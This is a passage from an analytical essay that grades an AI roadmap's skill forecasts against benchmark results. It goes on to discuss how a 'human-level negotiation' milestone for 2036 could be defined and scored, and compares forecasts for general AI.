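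For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), Sheng, Singh and colleagues asked people to look for questions that a leading model would get wrong. A wide range of the best models did poorly on those questions, although models were close to human accuracy on the ordinary test.

A more suitable test is Video-MMMU, a set of questions on 300 educational videos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a human score of 74.4%, and OpenAI reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Video understanding therefore came about seven years later than the roadmap predicted, going by OpenAI's own figure.

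Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score on SQuAD, the test for memory, in January 2018, three years before the roadmap's date. SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a phrase in the paragraph. In 2019, systems also reached the human score on a harder version, in which some questions have no answer.

The human score was probably too low. According to Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, the designers checked one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. A worker who chose "early in 1912" when the others chose "1912" would fail to match exactly despite having understood the question. The workers earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions every two minutes.

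SQuAD also tests memory very little, because the system can consult the paragraph while answering. Long documents are a better test. On one benchmark that Stanford HAI describes, experts with a 15-minute limit answered 53.7% of the questions correctly and the best model answered 57.7%. The model's lead is narrow even though the experts' time was limited, and it doesn't show that a system can remember a client from one month to the next. By the generous standard, systems reached the memory milestone in about 2025, four years late.

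For reasoning, Spohrer chose the SAT competition, in which programs race to decide whether logical formulas are satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. "A or B, but not both" is satisfiable, while "A and not A" isn't. The contest formulas can have millions of parts, and nobody would try to solve them by hand. The forecast can't be graded on this test because there is no human score to match.

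AI systems acquired the skill itself roughly when the roadmap predicted. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues reported that the best systems solved only 54.2% of a set of mathematical problems, while people solved 87%. Two years later, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Stanford HAI reports that by then models had also reached or approached the human level on PhD-level science questions.

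AI systems are weaker at reasoning about what they see. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls the usual way of making short, text-only reasoning tests obsolete. But when Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked which step of the manual first used each part, the top models were right only about 40% of the time.

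### Social interaction, conversation and debate (2027 to 2033)

In ROC Story, the test for social interaction, a system reads four sentences of an everyday story and chooses the more sensible of two endings. The human score is 100%, because the designers kept only stories on which their human checkers agreed. The best system had reached about 92% by 2019. Some earlier programs got over 70% without reading the stories, because the wrong endings tended to differ in style from the right ones.

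It is still an open question whether AI has this skill. Models have come close to the average person's score on a test of common-sense trick questions that Epoch AI mentions. In the negotiation and mediation experiments described earlier, models also dealt capably with people, but mostly in short typed exchanges.

ConvAI and the Alexa Prize are the tests for conversation. In the 2018 ConvAI contest, people rated on a four-point scale how engaging their partners were. The best program averaged 3.11 and human partners averaged 3.48. Later ConvAI contests changed the task. Amazon's Alexa Prize offered universities a bonus for a program that could hold a 20-minute conversation and earn an average rating of 4 out of 5. The 2021 winner held conversations of about 14 minutes and earned a rating of 3.28. Amazon chose the target itself, so reaching it wouldn't have shown that a program was as good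 as a person.

Language models became fluent without either contest. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. By the generous standard, machines could converse about five years earlier than the roadmap predicted.

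Summarisation, which the roadmap lists under 2033, came even earlier. In 2020 OpenAI found that people preferred its model's summaries of Reddit posts to those by the posts' own writers. Summarising meetings is harder, but Cornell and colleagues found that language models' meeting summaries scored about as well when the transcripts had error rates above 50% as when they had rates of about 11%. Either the models are very good at reconstructing what people meant, or the scoring doesn't detect lost details.

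The obvious test for debate came from IBM, Spohrer's own employer. In February 2019, its Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, before a live audience. It lost, with support for the subsidies falling from 79% to 62%. IBM had spent years building the system only for debate, and it searched a huge store of articles for arguments and evidence. By 2025, a general model could do well in a simpler format. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a few personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the typed debates where one side did better. Its opponents were ordinary members of the public, a much lower standard than Natarajan.

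### The count

| Skill | Test | Forecast year | Year the test was matched | Verdict on the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | CHiME | 2015 | 2015 | On time (2016, clear recordings) |
| Images | ImageNet | 2015 | 2015 | On time (2015) |
| Translation | WMT | 2015 | 2018 | Late (2018, news) |
| Video understanding | VQA | 2018 | 2021 | Late (about 2025) |
| Memory | SQuAD | 2021 | 2018 | Late (about 2025, long documents) |
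| Reasoning | SAT competition | 2024 | No human score | On time (about 2025, text problems) |
| Social interaction | ROC Story | 2027 | None on record; needs a perfect score | Open |
| Conversation | ConvAI; Alexa Prize | 2030 | ConvAI: not matched in 2018; Alexa Prize: no human score | Early (2025, typed) |
| Summarisation | No shared test with a human score | 2033 | Cannot be graded | Early (2020, short posts) |
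| Debate | Project Debater | 2033 | Not matched in 2019 | Early (2025, typed) |

Systems matched the human score early on one of the ten tests, on time on two and late on two. The other five have no human score or no recorded match. Three of the ten skills came early, three on time and three late, and one is still open.

The sample is tiny, and Spohrer filled in the 2015 column afterwards. Excluding that column leaves only two dated tests, SQuAD three years early and VQA three years late. Their average error is zero, but an average of two results is weak evidence that the roadmap is accurate.

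The three early skills also come from columns that aren't due yet, where no skill could have been late. In the columns for 2018, 2021 and 2024, two skills were late and one was on time, so the early skills aren't good evidence that AI generally beats the roadmap's dates.

All three on-time verdicts depend on the generous standard. The speech milestone would be late if it required recognising speech at a noisy dinner party, and the reasoning milestone would be late if it included the furniture manual. The image milestone would be late if it included reading clocks, which the best model in Stanford HAI's report did correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Some of the early verdicts might also change under a stricter standard.

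### Whether skills arrive in sequence

In the roadmap, skills arrive in a fixed order, starting with perception. Images and speech did come early, but the later skills did not follow the order. Summarisation, listed under 2033, arrived before video understanding, memory or reasoning. Five of the nine skills with a date (video, memory, reasoning, conversation and debate) are dated to about 2025, although the roadmap spread them over 15 years. Some of that bunching is due to when researchers ran suitable tests, and a few of the skills may have arrived a year or two earlier.

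Language models are probably the main cause. The systems that first matched people on CHiME, ImageNet, VQA and SQuAD were each designed or trained for one task. A language model learns from stories, arguments, summaries and conversations together, so a better model tends to be better at all of them. The falling cost of computing, which Spohrer cites, also helps with every skill.

General models could attempt many tasks before they could do each one well. Declerck and colleagues cite tests from early 2023 in which ChatGPT did about 25% worse on average than specialised systems. When it had to choose the more likely of two causes or effects of an event, it was right 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 100%. According to Stanford HAI, by early 2026 leading systems met or exceeded the human level on long-running tests of images, language and general knowledge.

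But skills haven't all advanced together. Children learn to read a clock years before they can prove a theorem, but the leading models won medals in mathematics while they still misread half the clocks. Which skills a model learns easily seems to depend partly on its training material, and text contains far more arguments than clock faces. The sequence is therefore a poor reason to expect models to learn negotiation last, nor is it a good reason to expect them to learn it soon, because a single skill can lag behind the rest for years.

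### The 2021 revision in hindsight

The apparent three-year delay in the May 2021 version made the roadmap slightly less accurate. It improved the predictions for translation, video understanding and memory, but moved those for the other six dated skills further from when the skills arrived. Using the rough dates in the table, the average error rises from about 4.7 to 5.2 years.

The revised grid would also put SQuAD's column at 2024, six years after machines passed the human score. A revision that used the results available in 2021 would have kept the dates for images and speech and delayed video understanding. It might also have moved summarisation earlier, since OpenAI had published its summarisation results in 2020. Progress in conversation was harder to foresee, because ChatGPT's release was still 18 months away.

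## What a fair verdict on the 2036 forecast requires

The verdicts on the roadmap's earlier columns depend on standards that somebody had to choose after seeing the results. People can still agree on standards for negotiation before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

### What the roadmap leaves open

Two strangers will grade a milestone the same way only if its wording settles eight things.

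| What to settle | Example of a firm answer | What the roadmap gives |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten unpublished cases with several issues each | "Negotiation" and a conference's call for papers |
| Opponents | People with money at stake who know they face a machine | Nothing |
| Human standard | Negotiators with ten years' experience | "Human level" |
| Reliability | No deal worse than walking away in 95% of attempts | Nothing |
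| Conditions | Typed talks over one week, with no human help | Nothing |
| Judge | Three people whom believers and sceptics both accept | Nothing |
| Deadline | 31 December 2036 | About 2036 |
| Probability | 60% | Nothing |

Even careful forecasters can leave their criteria unclear. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage put probabilities on a list of predictions for 2017, and in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) he found several of them hard to grade. He had given a 60% chance to progress in the video game StarCraft through deep learning, and had said he expected a program using it to finish in the top three of an annual contest. The best such program came fourth, though researchers had made progress on parts of the game. Brundage hadn't said whether a top-three finish was required or only an example of progress, and he decided to count the prediction as false.

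His numerical predictions also left some conditions unspecified. He expected the best system's median score on a set of Atari games to reach 300% to 500% of a professional tester's. One system scored 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best comparable system scored 223%. He counted the prediction as true because he had set no limit on computing. A negotiation milestone without such a limit could raise the same problem if a system passed only by running thousands of rehearsals before each reply.

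### Three meanings of "human-level negotiation"

The phrase has at least three reasonable meanings, and machines could satisfy them years apart. The thresholds below are partly arbitrary, as any would be, but they are specific enough to tell whether a machine has failed them.

- Student standard: One AI system negotiates 400 times with students who have finished a semester's course, in at least ten unpublished cases, playing every role equally often. Students also play the same cases 400 times with each other. The system passes if the results rule out, with 95% confidence, that it gains five percentage points less of the available value than students in the same roles. The joint value must also be no lower, and failed talks count as zero.
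- Professional standard: Independent researchers randomly assign 200 real negotiations, each with three or more parties, to the AI or to negotiators with ten years' experience. The talks come from at least three fields. The AI passes if assessors who don't know who negotiated rate its results at least as highly a year later.
- Acceptance standard: Three or more courts, ombudsmen or similar bodies offer people in real disputes an AI or a human mediator, at the same price and with the same wait. The AI passes if both sides accept it in at least half of the disputes and its settlements last as well as those of the human mediators.

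One large, well-run tournament could settle whether an AI meets the student standard. If results vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 40 of the AI's negotiations with 40 between students leaves a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to rule out a five-point shortfall. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about three. GPT-5's results against MBA students suggest that a current system might pass, but nobody has run a test of this size with the roles swapped.

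Testing a machine against the professional standard requires evidence from outside the classroom. Real clients have no points sheet, so they would have to write down their priorities before the talks. Otherwise they might decide afterwards that whatever they got was what they wanted. Contracts would also have to be assigned at random, so that a company couldn't give the machine only the easy ones.

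Tests with two parties also can't measure whether a negotiator can hold a coalition together when some members always have a reason to leave. Suppose three firms could save 90 by sharing a warehouse, while any two of them could save 70 without the third. If the three split their saving equally, each gets 30, but any two could leave and get 35 each. No other split is safe either, because giving every pair at least 70 would require a total of at least 105.

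Court and ombudsman records would provide the evidence for the acceptance standard. Equal prices matter because people may choose a worse mediator if it is free. Acceptance in half of all disputes is also harder to reach than it looks, because if each person independently has a 70% chance of accepting the AI, both sides accept it only 49% of the time. A mediator's skill would need a separate test.

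It is unclear which standard Spohrer had in mind. The student standard is the most consistent with his earlier tests, since the human scores for several of them came from online workers or a single annotator. But he compared cognitive mediators to a trusted doctor or lawyer, which suggests a professional standard, and the column's title suggests an acceptance standard. A fair grader would report the results for all three.

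### Scoring a date

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 for his 2017 predictions, a result he called slightly better than chance.

When a milestone could arrive in any year, forecasters can give the chance that it arrives by each of several dates. Suppose two people do this for the professional standard.

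| Forecaster | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2033 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

If a system passes in 2027, the right answer at every checkpoint is 1. A's errors are then 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, which give a mean squared error of about 0.50, compared with about 0.15 for B. Other arrival dates give different scores.

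| Milestone arrives | A's mean score | B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2031 to 2033 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 2034 to 2036 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Not by the end of 2036 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

A and B score almost the same if the milestone arrives between 2031 and 2033. A gets the same score whether the milestone arrives just before the final deadline or not at all, because a forecast of 50% is equally wrong either way. All four checkpoints depend on a single event, so a good score here would be weak evidence of skill. Comparing A with B properly would take many milestones.

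A bare "about 2036" can't be scored this way without adding probabilities that Spohrer didn't give. If it means a 50% chance by the end of 2036, it yields one number, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone arrives by then. If it means certainty that the milestone will arrive between 2034 and 2036, which Spohrer never claimed, the probabilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The forecast then scores a perfect 0 for an arrival in those years, 0.75 for an arrival in 2027 and 0.25 for no arrival.

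Spohrer's question about which experts would be surprised by an earlier or later date could have filled the gap. Suppose an expert would be surprised by any date before 2029 or after 2045, and "surprised" means giving each of those outcomes a one-in-ten chance. A 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2045 are enough to draw a rough curve and score it. But Spohrer did not define "surprised", so two experts with identical beliefs could answer differently.

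The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asks for these numbers directly. Its forecasters give the value they think has a 25% chance of being too high, then the values for 50% and 75%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. Asking each expert for a single best year and averaging the answers would hide both.

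### A bet with judges and a scenario with a pace

The bet Brundage later made with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, has most of what the roadmap lacks. Under the terms they published on 30 December 2024, Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, and it can take months and consult anyone it likes.

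The bet lets developers adapt a system to a task, using at most roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if the systems fall short, and Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if they succeed. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks success is at least 91% likely (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the odds are only a rough guide to his beliefs.

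The main weakness is in the harder tasks. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a novel is "Pulitzer-caliber", and giving the panel broad discretion just leaves its members to resolve that disagreement themselves.

A forecaster can also describe a whole path and grade the speed of progress along it. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes how AI might advance through 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares it with events up to the end of 2025. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. On a test of fixing software bugs, for example, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what the scenario predicted.

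Overall progress was about 0.65 times the forecast pace, but that figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast and 0.66 times the pace in another, because AI Futures Project had originally published an incorrect graph. In a reply to a reader, the group also accepted that one of its grades was arguably too harsh. It had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, so its grade showed no progress during the year although there had been some.

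The group publishes its data and explains these choices, so others can redo the calculation. Nobody can do this for negotiation on the roadmap, because it gives no intermediate values. With such values, the path might run from the student standard in 2028 to two-party talks with professionals in 2031 and multi-party talks in 2036. A grader would then have some idea by 2031 whether the last date was realistic.

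The same forecasters' successors to *AI 2027*, including *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), define a later milestone, the "automated coder", as an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A similar definition for negotiation would be easy to understand, but nobody could observe the preference until a company faced the choice. And even a mediocre AI might be worth keeping, as with Walmart's supplier contracts.

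### How a milestone can mislead

One brilliant deal would be weak evidence of negotiating ability, because a system can succeed once by luck. In 2017, Brundage gave a 70% chance that an AI would score more than 120% of a professional tester's level on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One run of an earlier system had already scored well above that, but other runs of the same system, starting from different random numbers, hadn't. Brundage had forgotten to specify whether the best run or a typical one would count, and he graded the prediction as false.

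Weak judging can also lead to a milestone being counted as met too early. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, by a program called Racter, was published in 1984. It was mostly disconnected nonsense and attracted interest because a computer had written it, but it would have met a milestone for the first published book by a machine. A company might let an AI sign a contract for the publicity, so a press release about the first AI-negotiated merger should be treated as weak evidence.

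As chess showed, a machine can also pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam, but the model invented facts and couldn't keep track of a long case, so it couldn't practise law. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls it "benchmaxxing" when developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the underlying skill. If business-school cases became a famous AI benchmark, developers would have a reason to train on cases like them.

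People sometimes change the threshold after making a forecast. Marcus and Brundage changed two of their ten tasks after signing. They added that the biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times. They also limited the task of translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check to proofs that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics or need a limited amount of further reading. This makes each proof easier, but the system must now translate 20 out of 20, and the reading limit was still "TBA".

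They made these changes openly, by agreement and long before the deadline, which is about the best way to do it. The risk of an unfair verdict is greater when one side changes the rules alone after seeing a result. For the 2036 forecast, a grader could keep the original wording, date every amendment and report the verdict under both the original and amended versions.

Finally, a high leaderboard rank may not predict how well a system does elsewhere, which is a particular problem for a roadmap based on open leaderboards. In 2025 researchers led by IBM ran a contest for AI agents that diagnose faults and plan maintenance in industrial equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered but only 11 completed both tracks. The teams competed on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers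 then tested their best entries on 11 hidden ones with unfamiliar equipment.

The correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 in the planning track and −0.13 in the execution track (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The team that led the public execution ranking fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two others rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. But the execution track had only 13 entries, and the leader's fall amounts to three of 11 scenarios, so chance could explain much of the reshuffling. The true correlation for the execution track could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45.

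The scoring formula also affected who won. The organisers gave execution more weight than planning, and by mistake they combined one component on a scale of 0 to 1 with others on a scale of 0 to 100. When they tried 80 alternative settings, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use this contest to argue that researchers should judge a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts the ranking on new material. They propose three tests, which would suit negotiation too:

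- Hold back some cases at random and see whether the order stays the same.
- Rank systems on one kind of case, such as job offers, and check the order on another, such as property sales.
- Reword the cases, rename the parties and add irrelevant details, none of which should matter.

They would stop worrying about a ranking if its correlation with most of these new rankings reached 0.85. This threshold is strict when few systems take part. If five models finish in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on job offers and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on property sales, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.80, even though no model has moved more than one place.

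*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper with no new experiments, and according to its abstract, its evidence "is too thin to confirm" the case. The hidden scenarios were simulations, so they show even less about how the agents would perform in a factory. The paper does give a good reason to be cautious about automatic judges. On one set of 30 industrial tasks, a language model's ratings had an agreement score of 0.61, while agreement among human experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

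### Forecasts for general AI

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, estimated the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 at about 8%. It defined general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It chose 2036 for reasons unrelated to Spohrer's forecast, so the matching dates are a coincidence.

The method started from researchers' record of failure since 1956. A rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1 in 66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is 65/66 × 66/67 and so on, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036.

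Open Philanthropy considered this too high, because the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Starting from 1 in 300 instead lowers the result to 4%. Counting growth in computing power or the number of researchers, rather than years, raises it again. A weighted mixture gave 8%, and other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%. Open Philanthropy deliberately left out evidence about how close AI seemed to the goal in 2021. The calculation was a starting point for people to adjust as evidence came in, and a lot of evidence has come in since.

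Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict much earlier dates. In October 2026 their median was 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI. The weaker question requires one system that can pass a typed Turing test, do well on school mathematics and a set of language puzzles, and learn Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger one requires a longer and harder Turing test, good results on exams and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car. Forecasters gave the stronger question about a 75% chance of being met by October 2036, which is roughly Spohrer's date.

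*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026 expected a longer wait. They were forecasting a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, and less by 2036. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a median of 2047.

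| Forecast | Date of reading | Approximate chance of general AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | 8% |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2026 | 75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Below 20% |

Much of the gap between the two current forecasts probably comes from their different definitions. Passing a fixed list of tests is easier than beating excellent professionals at every desk job, even if the list includes building a model car. The forecasts also come from different people, and the expert survey is several months older.

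The expert survey's question is also about what the panel will agree on rather than what will be true, and the results of such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misdescribed the results of an earlier question about the panel's future opinion, and the institute corrected it after readers objected.

### Which way forecasters have been wrong

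Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on recent mathematics and software benchmarks. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The 2026 survey also asked about the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

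Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on the bug-fixing test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%, though they also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Brundage was too optimistic about speech recognition in 2017, after relying on an expert who was confident of rapid progress.

Machines in the physical world have been the longest-running disappointment. Stone (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, revisits a 2016 report in which he and 16 other experts described life in 2030. He now thinks much of what they projected for transport, including driverless cars, is more realistic for 2040. He expects machines to keep overtaking the best people sooner in games and online tasks than in real-world ones.

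Even predictions one year ahead often fail. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own, and 33 came true in full, 13 in part and 23 not at all.

If Stone's distinction holds, forecasts for the three meanings of human-level negotiation are likely to be wrong in different directions. Typed cases with students resemble the benchmarks on which experts have been too cautious. Acceptance as a mediator depends on courts, liability and public habits, and looks more like driverless cars. Professional talks fall in between. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it is a reason not to move all three dates earlier just because AI has done well at mathematics.

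### Why negotiation and general AI need separate grades

Spohrer listed a general-AI contest among the tests in his 2036 column, but he didn't forecast general AI for that year. His 2018 post *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms* suggests that AI will be "solved" in a narrow sense by 2040 and in a broader one by 2060, where "solved" refers to the range of tasks that one model can do as well as an adult or an expert. He also warns there that no one can predict the future. Marking his 2036 date wrong because general AI hadn't arrived would conflict with his own later estimate.

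How much the two events overlap also depends on the definition of general AI. A system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would probably meet the professional standard for negotiation too, because the definition covers the work of lawyers, buyers and diplomats. But none of the tests in the Metaculus questions or the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet involves reaching a deal, so somebody could announce a general AI under those rules without anyone having checked whether it can negotiate.

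Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. One is that models have a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, in which case negotiation should improve along with everything else. The other is that companies work on many skills at once, each with its own training data. In that case, negotiation could fall behind if companies found it unprofitable or hard to score. Separate grades, rather than a combined one, would help tell these explanations apart.

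A combined grade can also hide a correct forecast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a system will meet the professional standard by 2036 and a 20% chance of general AI, and only the negotiation milestone is reached. The separate Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04. But if a grader scores only whether both happened, a forecaster who gave negotiation no chance gets a perfect score.
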